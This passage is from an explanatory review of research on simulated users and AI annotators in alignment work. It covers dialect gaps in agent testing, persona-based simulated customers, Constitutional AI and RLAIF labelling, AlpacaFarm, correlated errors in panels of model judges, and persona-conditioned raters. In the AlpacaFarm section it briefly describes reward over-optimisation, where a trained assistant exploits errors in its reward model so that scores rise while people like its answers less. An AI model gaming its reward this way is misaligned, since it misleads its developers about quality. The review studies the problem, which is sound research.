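The simulated customers were the poorest match for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian participants. Among Americans of all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The speakers of Standard American English were White and the others were Black, so the study can't fully separate dialect from other differences between the groups.

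The calibration errors are less certain than the success rates. A group of 40 people doing four tasks each provides only about 27 conversations per difficulty level, so chance would produce an error of several points. Perfect simulated customers would also produce some error, because the agent had probably been unlucky on a task it failed five times out of five and would do better on another try. With American participants, it succeeded on 30.8% of attempts at these tasks. Neither problem explains the gap in success between the two dialect groups.

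Conversations with simulated customers and with people also failed for different reasons. The researchers sampled 45 failures from each group and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of those with simulated customers, but only 24.5% of those with people. People usually caused the failures in their own conversations, by misunderstanding something or leaving out part of the task. Simulated customers also used polite phrases in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people.

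This study shows how tests with simulated users can mismeasure a finished agent's performance. The agent was never trained with simulated users, so the study does not test whether such training would widen the gap between dialects.

### Making simulated users less cooperative

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes an attempt to add the friction that simulated users lack. The researchers started with a short program that writes personas for any given task, had a language model rewrite it repeatedly, and kept the highest-scoring versions. The score combined how often a classifier mistook the simulated customers for people with how closely the group as a whole matched the spread of real conversations. The second part was stricter than coverage alone because it penalised both human behaviour that no persona came near and persona behaviour that no human came near.

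The resulting personas come with detailed instructions. One is an anxious commuter who types with one hand on a crowded train, sends fragments and ignores half of each question. The search found such habits even when all the starting personas were polite, patient and forthcoming. However, it needed real conversations as a target, including 495 from Zhou and colleagues' study.

| Average in customer-service chats | People | With personas | Default simulated user | Overlap with people: personas | Overlap with people: default |
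|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 9.2 | 11.4 | 54.6 | 86% | 16% |
| Words in opening message | 20 | 13 | 72 | 53% | 21% |
| Rate of polite phrases | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 69% | 40% |
| Rate of uncertain phrases | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 76% | 53% |

Across 19 such features, the personas' behaviour overlapped the human distribution by an average of 79%, compared with 56% for the default user. Overlap is the part that two distributions share. If 80% of people write short messages and 20% write long ones, a simulation in which everyone writes short messages overlaps by 80%, even though it leaves out everyone who writes long ones. The features were also compared one at a time, so the 79% doesn't show whether the right habits occur together in the same person. Most of the features count words and phrases, so they reveal little about what users want or misunderstand.

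Sixteen annotators judged 80.4% of the personas to be human, about the same as for real customers (80.0%) and far more than for the default user (46.5%). But rewarding human-likeness can count against unusual people, whom an assistant should also be able to serve. In one set of personas, the classifier gave a frustrated retired teacher a 97.5% chance of being human but gave only 25% to a meticulous clerk who writes in full, formal sentences, as some real people do.

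The researchers also tested the personas in training. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, on equal amounts of successful customer-service conversations. One copy learned only from conversations with the default user, and the other from a mixture that included the personas. Thirty-six people then had a total of 239 chats with the two agents without knowing which was which. The agent trained with personas completed 36.4% of the tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other agent. It also took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6% for the other.

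The 23% improvement that the paper reports for the first result is relative, and the absolute difference is 6.9 percentage points. If each chat counts as independent, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the true effect could be zero. The test may also have favoured the agent trained with personas. On-screen cards offered participants two ideas for what to do next, one cooperative and one resistant, such as doubting the agent or withholding a detail. Participants wrote their own messages and could ignore the cards, but the cards encouraged the kind of behaviour the personas had been built to supply.

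The researchers used hundreds of real customers' conversations to develop the personas, but the trial didn't include an agent trained directly on those conversations. It therefore can't show whether turning them into simulated users works better than training on them directly.

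## Do AI annotators disagree the way human annotators do?

In Suh and colleagues' experiments, language models played the users and scored the assistant's replies. An AI annotator is a model that scores or compares answers in place of a person. Training on its labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and follows the same steps as training on human feedback. If AI annotators agree with one another more than people do, the reward model is trained on less varied labels than a human pool would give.

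### How a model produces a preference label

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without asking people to label harm. They made each label as follows:

1. The assistant writes two answers to a prompt meant to provoke bad behaviour.
2. A second model receives the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and a written principle. One principle asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
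3. The researchers take the probabilities that this model assigns to "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to one. Probabilities of 0.54 and 0.18, for example, become a label of 75% for A.
4. The labels then train a reward model, as human labels would.

Bai and colleagues wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles and picked one at random for each comparison, which made the reward model more robust than using the same one every time. They produced 182,831 harmlessness labels this way, but still used 135,296 human comparisons to teach helpfulness.

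A label of 75% for answer A reflects the model's uncertainty about which answer fits the principle, not the share of people who would choose A. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, it usually committed to one option, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Assistants trained on these labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers limited every probability to between 40% and 60%. They chose this range because it improved training, and did not measure how people divide.

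Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harm labels. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers told these workers to prefer answers that engaged with a request over equally harmless answers that dodged it. The people who supplied the earlier human labels had no such instruction and probably favored answers that dodged.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) reported in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that AI and human labels gave comparable results in summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They also got good results when they skipped the reward model and took scores directly from a language model during training.

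Developers now use AI feedback to grade answers against rubrics as well as to choose between two answers. Lambert describes how this extends reinforcement learning to tasks with no checkable answer. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a model receives Anthropic's full published constitution for Claude, explains in two or three sentences which of several answers fits it best, and then names that answer. A model also grades each answer on several rubric items. These labels apply one document's standards, so they don't show how a varied group of people would disagree about the same answers.

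*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines AI labels as biased whenever the AI's probability of preferring one answer differs from the human probability, even if both favour the same answer.

### AlpacaFarm's attempt to copy human variation

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *AlpacaFarm* to build the missing variation into AI labels. They wanted a cheap simulation for comparing training methods before paying for human data. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%), but it was far more consistent than people are.

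They therefore built a pool of 13 annotators, five using GPT-4, four using ChatGPT and four using an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. The prompts differed in their format, their worked examples and the number of comparisons they handled at once. Two prompts asked for a preference for long or short answers, but none described a person. The researchers also flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate how people contradict themselves.

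They checked whether this reproduced reward over-optimisation. A reward model only approximates its raters' preferences, so if training pushes too hard for high scores, the assistant starts to exploit the reward model's errors. The scores keep rising while people like the answers less. The table combines the main experiment with a follow-up that separated the effects of the pool and the flips. Variability is how often one label differed from the majority of three labels from the same source.

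| Source of training labels | Variability | Over-optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.35 | Yes |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |
| Pool of 13 annotators | 0.26 | No |
| One GPT-4 prompt, with flips | Not reported | Yes |
| Pool of 13 annotators, with flips | 0.43 | Yes, the strongest of the AI sources |

The random flips were the main reason results stopped improving with more optimisation. Without them, results kept improving, even with 13 different annotators. The researchers chose 25% because it was the lowest flip rate they tried that produced the effect. AlpacaFarm therefore reproduced one symptom of noisy human data, but that doesn't show that its annotators disagreed for the same reasons humans do.

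As a tool for choosing methods, the simulation worked well. The ranking of 11 systems in simulation almost matched their ranking in the human version (a correlation of 0.98). As a source of training data it did badly. People compared the trained assistants' answers with Davinci003's:

| Training | Win rate with people |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no preference training | 44% |
| Labels from the noisy pool | 43% |
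| Labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Human labels | 55% |

The labels that best imitated human variability produced no improvement, while the consistent GPT-4 labels produced about half the gain that human labels did. Human labels did best despite their noise, so they presumably captured something about people's tastes that GPT-4's labels lacked. But the human judges came from the same small pool of crowd workers who had supplied the training labels, and the researchers had picked those workers partly because they agreed with the researchers' own choices. The five-point lead over GPT-4 is also only just outside the range of chance, since each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

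### Why random flips can't replace a minority

Flipping a quarter of all labels turns a probability p of choosing A into 0.25 + 0.5p. A unanimous choice becomes a 75–25 split, and an even split stays even. The flips weaken every preference but reverse none, so Dubois and colleagues describe the noisy and noise-free pools as having the same underlying preferences.

A lasting minority preference produces a different pattern of disagreement from random noise, even when the total is the same. Suppose a quarter of raters prefer brief answers, and this makes them disagree with everyone else on 40 of 100 pairs. Their dissenting labels make up 10% of all labels. Flipping 10% of labels at random would produce just as many dissenting labels, but they would be scattered across all raters and pairs.

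| | Random flips | Lasting minority |
|---|---|---|
| Dissenting labels overall | 10% | 10% |
| Dissent on the 40 pairs where brevity matters | 10% | 25% |
| Dissent on the other 60 pairs | 10% | 0% |
| Chance that a dissenter dissents again on the same pair | 10% | 100% |

Only the second set contains people who reliably like brief answers. In the first, persistent disagreement, as Saravanan and colleagues define it, is zero.

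### How often AI annotators agree

*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) had three doctoral students and six language models choose between answers to 300 Chinese prompts. The three pairs of students agreed 77%, 79% and 80% of the time. Of the 15 pairs of models, 13 agreed more than 90% of the time and the other two just under 90%.

The method probably widened this gap. Each model scored every answer on four criteria, with each pair shown in both orders, and averaging those scores removes some inconsistency. The students only chose a winner or a tie. But all three students were native Chinese speakers with research interests in computer science, so a more varied group might have agreed less.

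Safety labels are more open to dispute. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of AI annotators gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the items in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and that models from the same family also disagreed. It cites earlier findings that people disagree more than models do on such tasks.

Two of Jin and colleagues' students agreed with every model more often than they agreed with each other. This can happen if the models stay close to a common view and each person sometimes departs from it. For example, if each person independently departs from it on 12% of pairs, two people agree 79% of the time, while a model that always follows the common view agrees with each of them 88% of the time. The third student agreed with the six models 74–80% of the time, compared with 81–90% for the other two students. If the third student's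 tastes were distinctive, replacing the students with any of the models would have lost more of that student's tastes than of the others'.

### Agreement with the majority can hide a lost minority

Suppose 80% of raters share one set of preferences and 20% share another, and the two groups disagree on 40 of 100 pairs. An AI annotator that copies the larger group agrees with a randomly chosen rater 92% of the time, while two randomly chosen raters agree with each other 87% of the time. The AI annotator scores better than a human one on the usual standard, agreement with human raters, even though it contradicts the smaller group on all 40 disputed pairs.

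Formal tests of whether an AI may replace human annotators can also favor the larger group of raters. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulates a larger and a smaller group. An AI that follows the larger group passes the paper's test at high rates, while one that follows the smaller group rarely passes. That is the right result if the aim is to keep what raters have in common, but the paper recommends other versions of the test for developers who want each group represented.

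The test also becomes too easy when people hardly agree, because it allows more error as human disagreement grows. Even an AI that answered at random began to pass when human agreement was 0.1 or lower, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper recommends using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. On a similar scale, agreement was below 0.2 for four of the five racial groups in the DICES-350 safety data, so the test may be unsuitable for some of the judgments that matter most for alignment.

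Whether an AI annotator agrees with humans also depends on which humans the developer hired. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied a dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair of answers. On 2,885 pairs, the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of those pairs. Three AI annotators all sided with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Jha suggests that the AI annotators may have learned from crowd workers' preferences, but did not test this.

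### Whether models and people disagree about the same things

The best evidence that AI disagreement resembles human disagreement comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently sorted 100 texts from each of 14 published studies using written coding rules, as did 13 language models and a group of crowd workers. Every model except one older, weaker one agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models also disagreed most on the texts the researchers disagreed about. Clearer rules increased agreement both among people and between people and the more capable models.

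These results suggest that people and models find the same texts ambiguous. But the coders were meant to apply a rule, such as deciding whether a speech fits a definition, and not to use their own values. Preference raters are often meant to use theirs, so two of them may understand an answer perfectly and still differ over whether they like it.

A model may correctly identify which items people disagree about most but misjudge how much they disagree, so *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) measures the two abilities separately. If a share p of people would say yes to an item, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p). Suppose people split 50–50 on one item and 90–10 on another, and a model predicts 80–20 and 98–2. The model ranks the items correctly, but it predicts variances of 0.16 and 0.02 when the true ones are 0.25 and 0.09. *LLMs Capture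 Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) summarises this line of work as finding that models generally struggle to predict human disagreement.

AI annotators also contradict themselves for reasons that have little to do with taste. When Jha swapped the order of the two answers, the three annotators reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of items. Changing only the required reply format changed one annotator's answer on more than half of the items. A developer could collect many varied labels this way, but the variation would not reflect differences between people.

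### Panels of different models

Using several models from different companies seems a natural way to get a range of opinions. How much it helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, n judges provide as much statistical information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula follows from the variance of an average, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n when errors are independent but is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times larger when they are correlated. Ten judges with ρ = 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more judges hardly helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.67 in this case.

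Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ on RewardBench, a test in which one of two answers is known to be better, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had answers from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when its answer differed from the majority's.

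| Panel | Task | ρ | Judges | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | RewardBench | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Safety preferences | 0.60 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones | RewardBench | 0.19 | 11 | 3.8 |
| Nine models from seven families | Sentence pairs | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 |
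| People | Sentence pairs | About 0.08 | 10 | 5.8 |

Kohli estimated the human figure by drawing ten answers per question from the pooled human responses, a method that ignores lasting differences between individuals. On two similar datasets, the human figures were 4.8 and 4.0, compared with 2.4 and 2.5 for the models.

Choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors less correlated. Among the leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study, the average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among Google's own models. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Varying the prompt style didn't help on RewardBench either, where two small judges prompted in different styles shared errors as much as two prompted in the same style.

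The similarity extends to what models write. Kohli cites two studies. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues found that models gave very similar responses to open-ended requests, both within and across model families.

A unanimous panel can therefore be misleading. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions, and on 9.1% of those they contradicted the human majority. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have done so about 0.02% of the time. The amount of disagreement within the panel also correlated only weakly with the amount among people (0.30). Hossain and colleagues found that counting every vote as separate evidence made one system look significantly better than another in up to 28% of comparisons where a sounder test found no clear difference.

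A higher effective number doesn't guarantee better labels. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised it from 1.9 to 3.8, because weak and strong models make different mistakes. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. The formula also doesn't measure variety of values, because it counts every departure from the reference answer as an error. An annotator that reliably represented a minority's views would therefore be scored as inaccurate.

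### When agreement is an advantage

When an answer can be checked, most disagreement between raters is error, so a consistent annotator is better than a varied one. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer on 91–93% of RewardBench pairs. Their lead over the small open models was greatest where the task had a clear standard. They led by 26 points on RewardBench but by only 6 on safety preferences, where their average accuracy was 71%.

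AI labels are also cheaper. In 2023, a thousand comparisons cost Dubois and colleagues $300 with crowd workers and $6 with the noisy pool, partly because random flips left only half the pairs needing a real judgment. Developers who change their principles can relabel all their data without hiring anyone, which was one of Bai and colleagues' reasons for using a constitution.

Human labels aren't always better than AI labels. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, crowd workers agreed with the careful human coders much less than the models did, although they too disagreed more on the texts that divided those coders. So a capable model may be a better substitute for a careful person than a hurried person is when the task is to apply a written rule to many texts. A developer can also write a rule that settles whether an assistant should prefer brief answers, and AI annotators will apply it consistently.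 But the developer can't learn from those labels how many users like brief answers.

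## Does giving a model a persona make it rate like such a person?

One way to get varied labels from a single model is to have it imitate different people. A persona-conditioned rater is an AI annotator that receives a description of a person along with the text it judges. Personas can make a model's labels vary, but not necessarily in the way people's labels do, so variation and its similarity to human variation need separate tests.

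### From a line of demographics to a rating history

*Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies that used personas and sorted the persona descriptions by form. Some are written in the second person ("Your race is Black"), and others are written in the first person or list a person's tastes. A few studies instead build the persona from a real person's survey answers or chat history.

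The model can then write a short explanation from the persona's point of view and finish with a numerical rating. Alternatively, researchers can skip the explanation and read off the probability the model gives to each point on the scale, which yields a distribution of ratings from one prompt. The most detailed personas replace the description with the person's own earlier ratings, sometimes with the person's reasons for them.

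### Personas do make labels vary

*Personas with Attitudes* (Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher, 2024) used 1,000 personas from Persona Hub, a collection that language models wrote by guessing who might read or write a given piece of web text. One persona is a retiree in the Auckland suburbs who holds Sunday barbecues. Two small open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, labelled 571 posts as toxic or not, once with each persona and 1,000 times without one.

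The researchers scored each run against the majority verdict of six human annotators. Scores varied much more with personas than without. When the highest-, middle- and lowest-scoring personas labelled the posts 30 more times each, their scores fell in almost the same order. The effect of a persona is therefore stable, unlike the random flips in AlpacaFarm.

But this shows only that some personas moved a model further from the human majority than others did. The traits that raised agreement with people also differed between models. Mistral agreed more when its personas were appreciative or sought advice, and Qwen when they were critical or sceptical. If the labels reflected how such people judge, the same trait should at least have moved both models in the same direction.

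The researchers then inserted the word "black" or "conservative" into neutral personas. Earlier research had found that conservative people were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. The table gives average toxicity ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Posts | Model | "Black" personas | "Conservative" personas |
|---|---|---|---|
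| African American English | Qwen | 3.39 | 3.43 |
| African American English | Mistral | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| Anti-Black | Qwen | 4.69 | 4.61 |
| Anti-Black | Mistral | 4.51 | 4.58 |

Three of the four differences are in the direction the human findings would suggest, but none exceeds 0.09 points, and only Qwen's shifts on anti-Black posts are statistically significant. Ratings of a few posts differed much more. With Qwen, "black" personas rated a greeting containing a reclaimed slur 2.31 points lower than "conservative" personas did. The model had learned some relevant information, but it made little difference to the ratings of most posts.

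### A few personas resemble most of the annotators

*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) used ConvAbuse, a dataset in which eight people with expertise in gender studies judged whether users were abusing a chatbot. Llama 2 13B, now an old model, labelled the same conversations with eight personas built from those annotators' demographics.

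The persona of a white British woman called Olivia was the closest match for seven of the eight annotators, and that of a white woman from the United Kingdom called Sophia was the closest for the eighth. None of the other six personas was anyone's closest match, although some may have been a close second. The annotators had similar backgrounds, so it isn't surprising that one persona resembled several of them. But one of the six that were never closest, Emma, had a description that differed from Olivia's only in the name.

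The personas also agreed with one another more than people did. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.91 for the personas at the lowest temperature and 0.65 for people. Raising the temperature to 0.8 cut the personas' agreement to 0.60. It also made their labels much harder for a trained model to predict, as one would expect if the extra disagreement was mostly noise.

The researchers trained small models to predict each rater's labels, with and without information about who the rater was. The table gives the models' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy out of 100.

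| Training labels | Test labels | Text only | Text and rater's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's | People's | 85.9 | 88.6 |
| Personas' | Personas' | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Personas' | People's | 83.1 | 84.2 |
| Olivia's and Sophia's only | People's | 85.4 | 85.9 |

Knowing who the rater was helped predict people's labels but not the personas'. People apparently had lasting habits that the personas lacked. Models trained on persona labels were also worse at predicting human labels than models trained on human labels. Using only the two best-matching personas recovered some of the loss, but identifying those two required the human labels.

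In a second dataset, about Brexit, the ratings from a male Muslim migrant persona were closest to those of two annotators with a Western background. This is weak evidence because the prompt was about hatred towards Brexit, while the annotators had looked for hate speech in tweets about Brexit and immigration.

### Personas can misrepresent the groups they name

A persona might fail to match any individual but still reproduce how a group rates. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this with 23 open models and 971 people's ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. They compared whole distributions of ratings, using a score that depends on how much probability is in the wrong place and how far it would have to move. On a five-point scale, the score is

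s = 1 − (1/4) · Σ_{k=1..4} | P_k − Q_k |,

where P_k is the share of the model's ratings at or below point k, and Q_k is the group's share. A perfect match scores 1. For one comment, four men gave offensiveness ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women gave 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups averaged 2.5, but the women were much more divided. With a female persona, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on the lowest rating and scored 0.67. With a male persona it scored 0.91.

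Without a persona, the models' ratings best matched those of White and college-educated people. Adding a persona hardly changed the average score of instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow users' requests, but the match improved for some groups and worsened for others. It improved slightly for White people. Telling the models to rate as a Black person lowered their match with Black people's ratings by 0.033. For offensiveness alone, the drop was 0.074 for Black people and 0.087 for Black women.

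For each group, the table shows how far the group's average rating was from the overall average and how far the persona moved instruction-tuned models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group and task | Real difference | Shift from persona |
|---|---|---|
| White, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

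The "Black" persona exaggerated a real difference, the "woman" persona created one where almost none existed, and the "Asian" persona moved politeness ratings in the wrong direction.

A persona can also bring a model's ratings closer to a group's without capturing that group's view. The models' politeness ratings started too low, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people, so anything that raised them tended to help. Only 5 of 11 personas moved the ratings in the direction that the group differed from the average. Models without instruction tuning improved for every group, but from a lower starting point.

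Adding more demographic detail to a prompt doesn't reliably bring a model's ratings closer to people's. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the demographic attributes recorded in five datasets. For toxicity, four of five models agreed best with people when the prompt included one to three of the eight attributes, and none did best with all eight. Luck may explain part of this, since they tried 56 combinations of three attributes but only one of all eight. For politeness, four of the five models did best with no demographics. Adding race cut Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252, on a scale where 0 is chance.

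A stronger model, GPT-5.2, performed similarly poorly in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026). Its confidence intervals for age groups' offensiveness ratings contained the true value 13.3% of the time with personas and 11.7% without them. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) reports that the persona that best predicted a group's labels did not always belong to that group, though personas changed accuracy only slightly.

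### Adding persona labels to human ones

Persona labels might still be useful as a supplement to human ratings. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents DEM-MoE, a model that predicts one person's rating from the text and the person's identity and demographics. The model sends each judgment to two or three of its several small networks, or "experts", so people with similar backgrounds can share an expert. Trained on human ratings alone, it outperformed the models it was compared with in every demographic group on a large toxicity dataset.

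Human ratings from some groups were scarce, so the researchers tested whether language models given personas could add to them. Four models rated texts from the perspective of given demographic profiles. The table shows how their ratings correlated with people's. The safety data come from DICES-350, and the doctor–patient data are ratings of how well doctors communicated with men who had prostate cancer.

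| Model | Offensiveness | Politeness | Safety | Doctor–patient | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Xu and colleagues describe the persona-prompted models' ratings as moderately aligned with people's, but they did not compare them with ratings from the same models without personas. Some comments offend almost everyone, so a model that ignored its persona and only read the text would also correlate with human ratings.

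The researchers also compared the models' average error with the error from always predicting the dataset's mean rating. Llama beat this baseline on offensiveness (0.78 against 0.82), toxicity (0.93 against 1.05) and safety (0.49 against 0.83), but did worse on politeness (0.93 against 0.85) and doctor–patient communication (1.02 against 0.87). The only other model to beat it was QwQ, and only on safety.

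Llama's low error on safety is less impressive given its correlation of only 0.20. Always giving the most common answer can produce a lower average error than predicting the mean, as with the survey question that people answered with 2 or 8.

Xu and colleagues then created four versions of DEM-MoE's training data with added persona labels. In three versions, they chose personas at random and gave each text half as many persona labels as it had human ones, an equal number, or enough to bring every text up to the same total. In the fourth, they picked personas to represent clusters of similar raters, along with others far from those clusters.

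They also tried three ways of combining the data: training on persona labels and then human labels, mixing the two equally, and weighting the persona labels. Persona labels got higher weights if they were close to human ratings and came from rare groups, so calculating the weights required human ratings.

The effect depended on the dataset:

- For offensiveness and safety, where people disagreed a lot, mixing in persona labels reduced the error.
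- For politeness, where people agreed more, there was little benefit. The lowest error came from weighted labels from the cluster-based personas.
- For doctor–patient communication, persona labels did not help, and those from the cluster-based personas did worst. Xu and colleagues suggest that these ratings depend on personal experience of healthcare.

For offensiveness and safety, randomly chosen personas helped more than those selected to represent different kinds of rater. The extra labels may therefore have helped by giving the model more practice with the texts, not by supplying missing points of view. Adding the same number of persona-free labels would have tested this. Every version also trained on human ratings, so the experiment doesn't show that persona labels can replace human ones, and Xu and colleagues advise against using persona labels that way.

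### How little demographics explain

Even a perfect demographic persona could not predict an individual's ratings well. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) reports that for many language-rating tasks, demographics and similar variables explained less than 10% of the variance in people's labels. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, explaining 10% of the variance reduces the typical error only from 1 point to √0.9, or about 0.95 points. A person who knew only a rater's age, race, gender and education would face the same limit. Most disagreement in DICES-350 was also within demographic groups. Personas did better on survey questions where these variables explained much more of the variation.

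A person's past ratings contain information that demographics leave out. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that training language models on raters' demographics did not significantly improve predictions of individuals' ratings, but training on the individuals' own annotations improved them by a relatively large margin.

### Imitating a person from past judgments

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on preferences between chatbot answers. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of answers to conversations from Anthropic's HH dataset and could also choose "neutral". Each person judged 100 pairs for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, then watched a replay of their work and explained their decisions aloud. A language model was given up to eight of a person's earlier judgments, sometimes with these explanations, and predicted that person's choices on 60 other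 pairs.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Models told nothing about the rater | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| PersonaJudge, average of 64 settings | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| PersonaJudge, recommended setting | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The recommended setting used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight judgments and the person's spoken reasons. He et al. chose this setting using the test pairs used to score it, so its scores are probably somewhat too high. Adding records of where people clicked and how long they looked at each answer usually made predictions worse.

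Some of the gain came from information about the particular person. In a matched comparison, examples from the rater being predicted gave 47.7% accuracy on harmlessness and 51.5% on helpfulness, while examples from other raters gave 45.0% and 47.1%. But PersonaJudge did not significantly beat always predicting a person's most frequent answer. It was 1.9 percentage points worse on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness.

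The hardest cases were those where a person disagreed with the majority, which also matter most for diversity. PersonaJudge predicted the person's answer correctly in 36.7% of these cases on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. Copying the majority would score zero, but guessing at random among the three options would score about 33%. People who often disagreed with the majority were also harder to predict overall. The researchers never asked anyone to judge the same pair twice, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

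### Detailed and featureless personas in design tests

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) examines whether detailed personas improve predictions of which visual design people will prefer. The researchers had GPT-4.1 simulate the participants in 29 tests, in which 2,073 people had completed 78 choice tasks. All three researchers work for UXtweak, whose online platform runs such tests with real people and supplied the 29 used here.

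In the main version, a prompt described the whole audience, including its mix of ages, education and personalities. The model then wrote answers for 20 people at a time. The simulated choices differed significantly from people's in 44% of tasks. When the researchers removed all the details about the audience, the choices differed significantly in 46% of tasks, and the simulated preferences barely changed.

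Simulating participants one at a time, each with their own details, was much worse. The simulated choices differed from people's in 91% of tasks and varied far less. The researchers measured variety by entropy, scaled so that 0 means everyone picks the same design and 1 means an even split. The last column gives the split between two designs that would produce each value.

| Source of choices | Average entropy | Equivalent split |
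|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 72–28 |
| GPT-4.1, whole audience in one prompt | 0.93 | 65–35 |
| GPT-4.1, one person at a time | 0.28 | 95–5 |

Describing each person separately removed most of the variety here. The group prompt produced more variety, perhaps because, as Kuric and colleagues suggest, it led the model to expect a range of answers. It also made people look more evenly divided than they were.

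### How often studies check their personas

Only 22 of the 63 studies (35%) that Batzner and colleagues reviewed explicitly discussed in their main text whether their personas represented real people. Even fewer may have compared their personas with the population they were meant to represent. In 27 of the 63 studies, that population was the general public. The review covered papers published at leading AI conferences between January 2023 and April 2025 that mentioned "persona" in the title or abstract, and many of them concerned chatbots and personalisation rather than rating. The reviewers also found that studies often did not compare performance across social groups. Such a comparison revealed the losses for Black raters in Occhipinti and colleagues' experiment.

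## Which kinds of human variation do synthetic populations miss?

The most detailed evidence of what synthetic populations miss comes from surveys and economic games, where researchers can compare simulated people with real ones question by question. There is less direct evidence from alignment data. It includes the studies of persona-conditioned safety and toxicity ratings and the PersonaJudge experiment, in which a model predicted individuals' choices between chatbot answers. The survey findings below probably apply to simulated raters too, but this is an inference, because reporting one's own opinions differs from judging an assistant's answer.

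### Averages and directions

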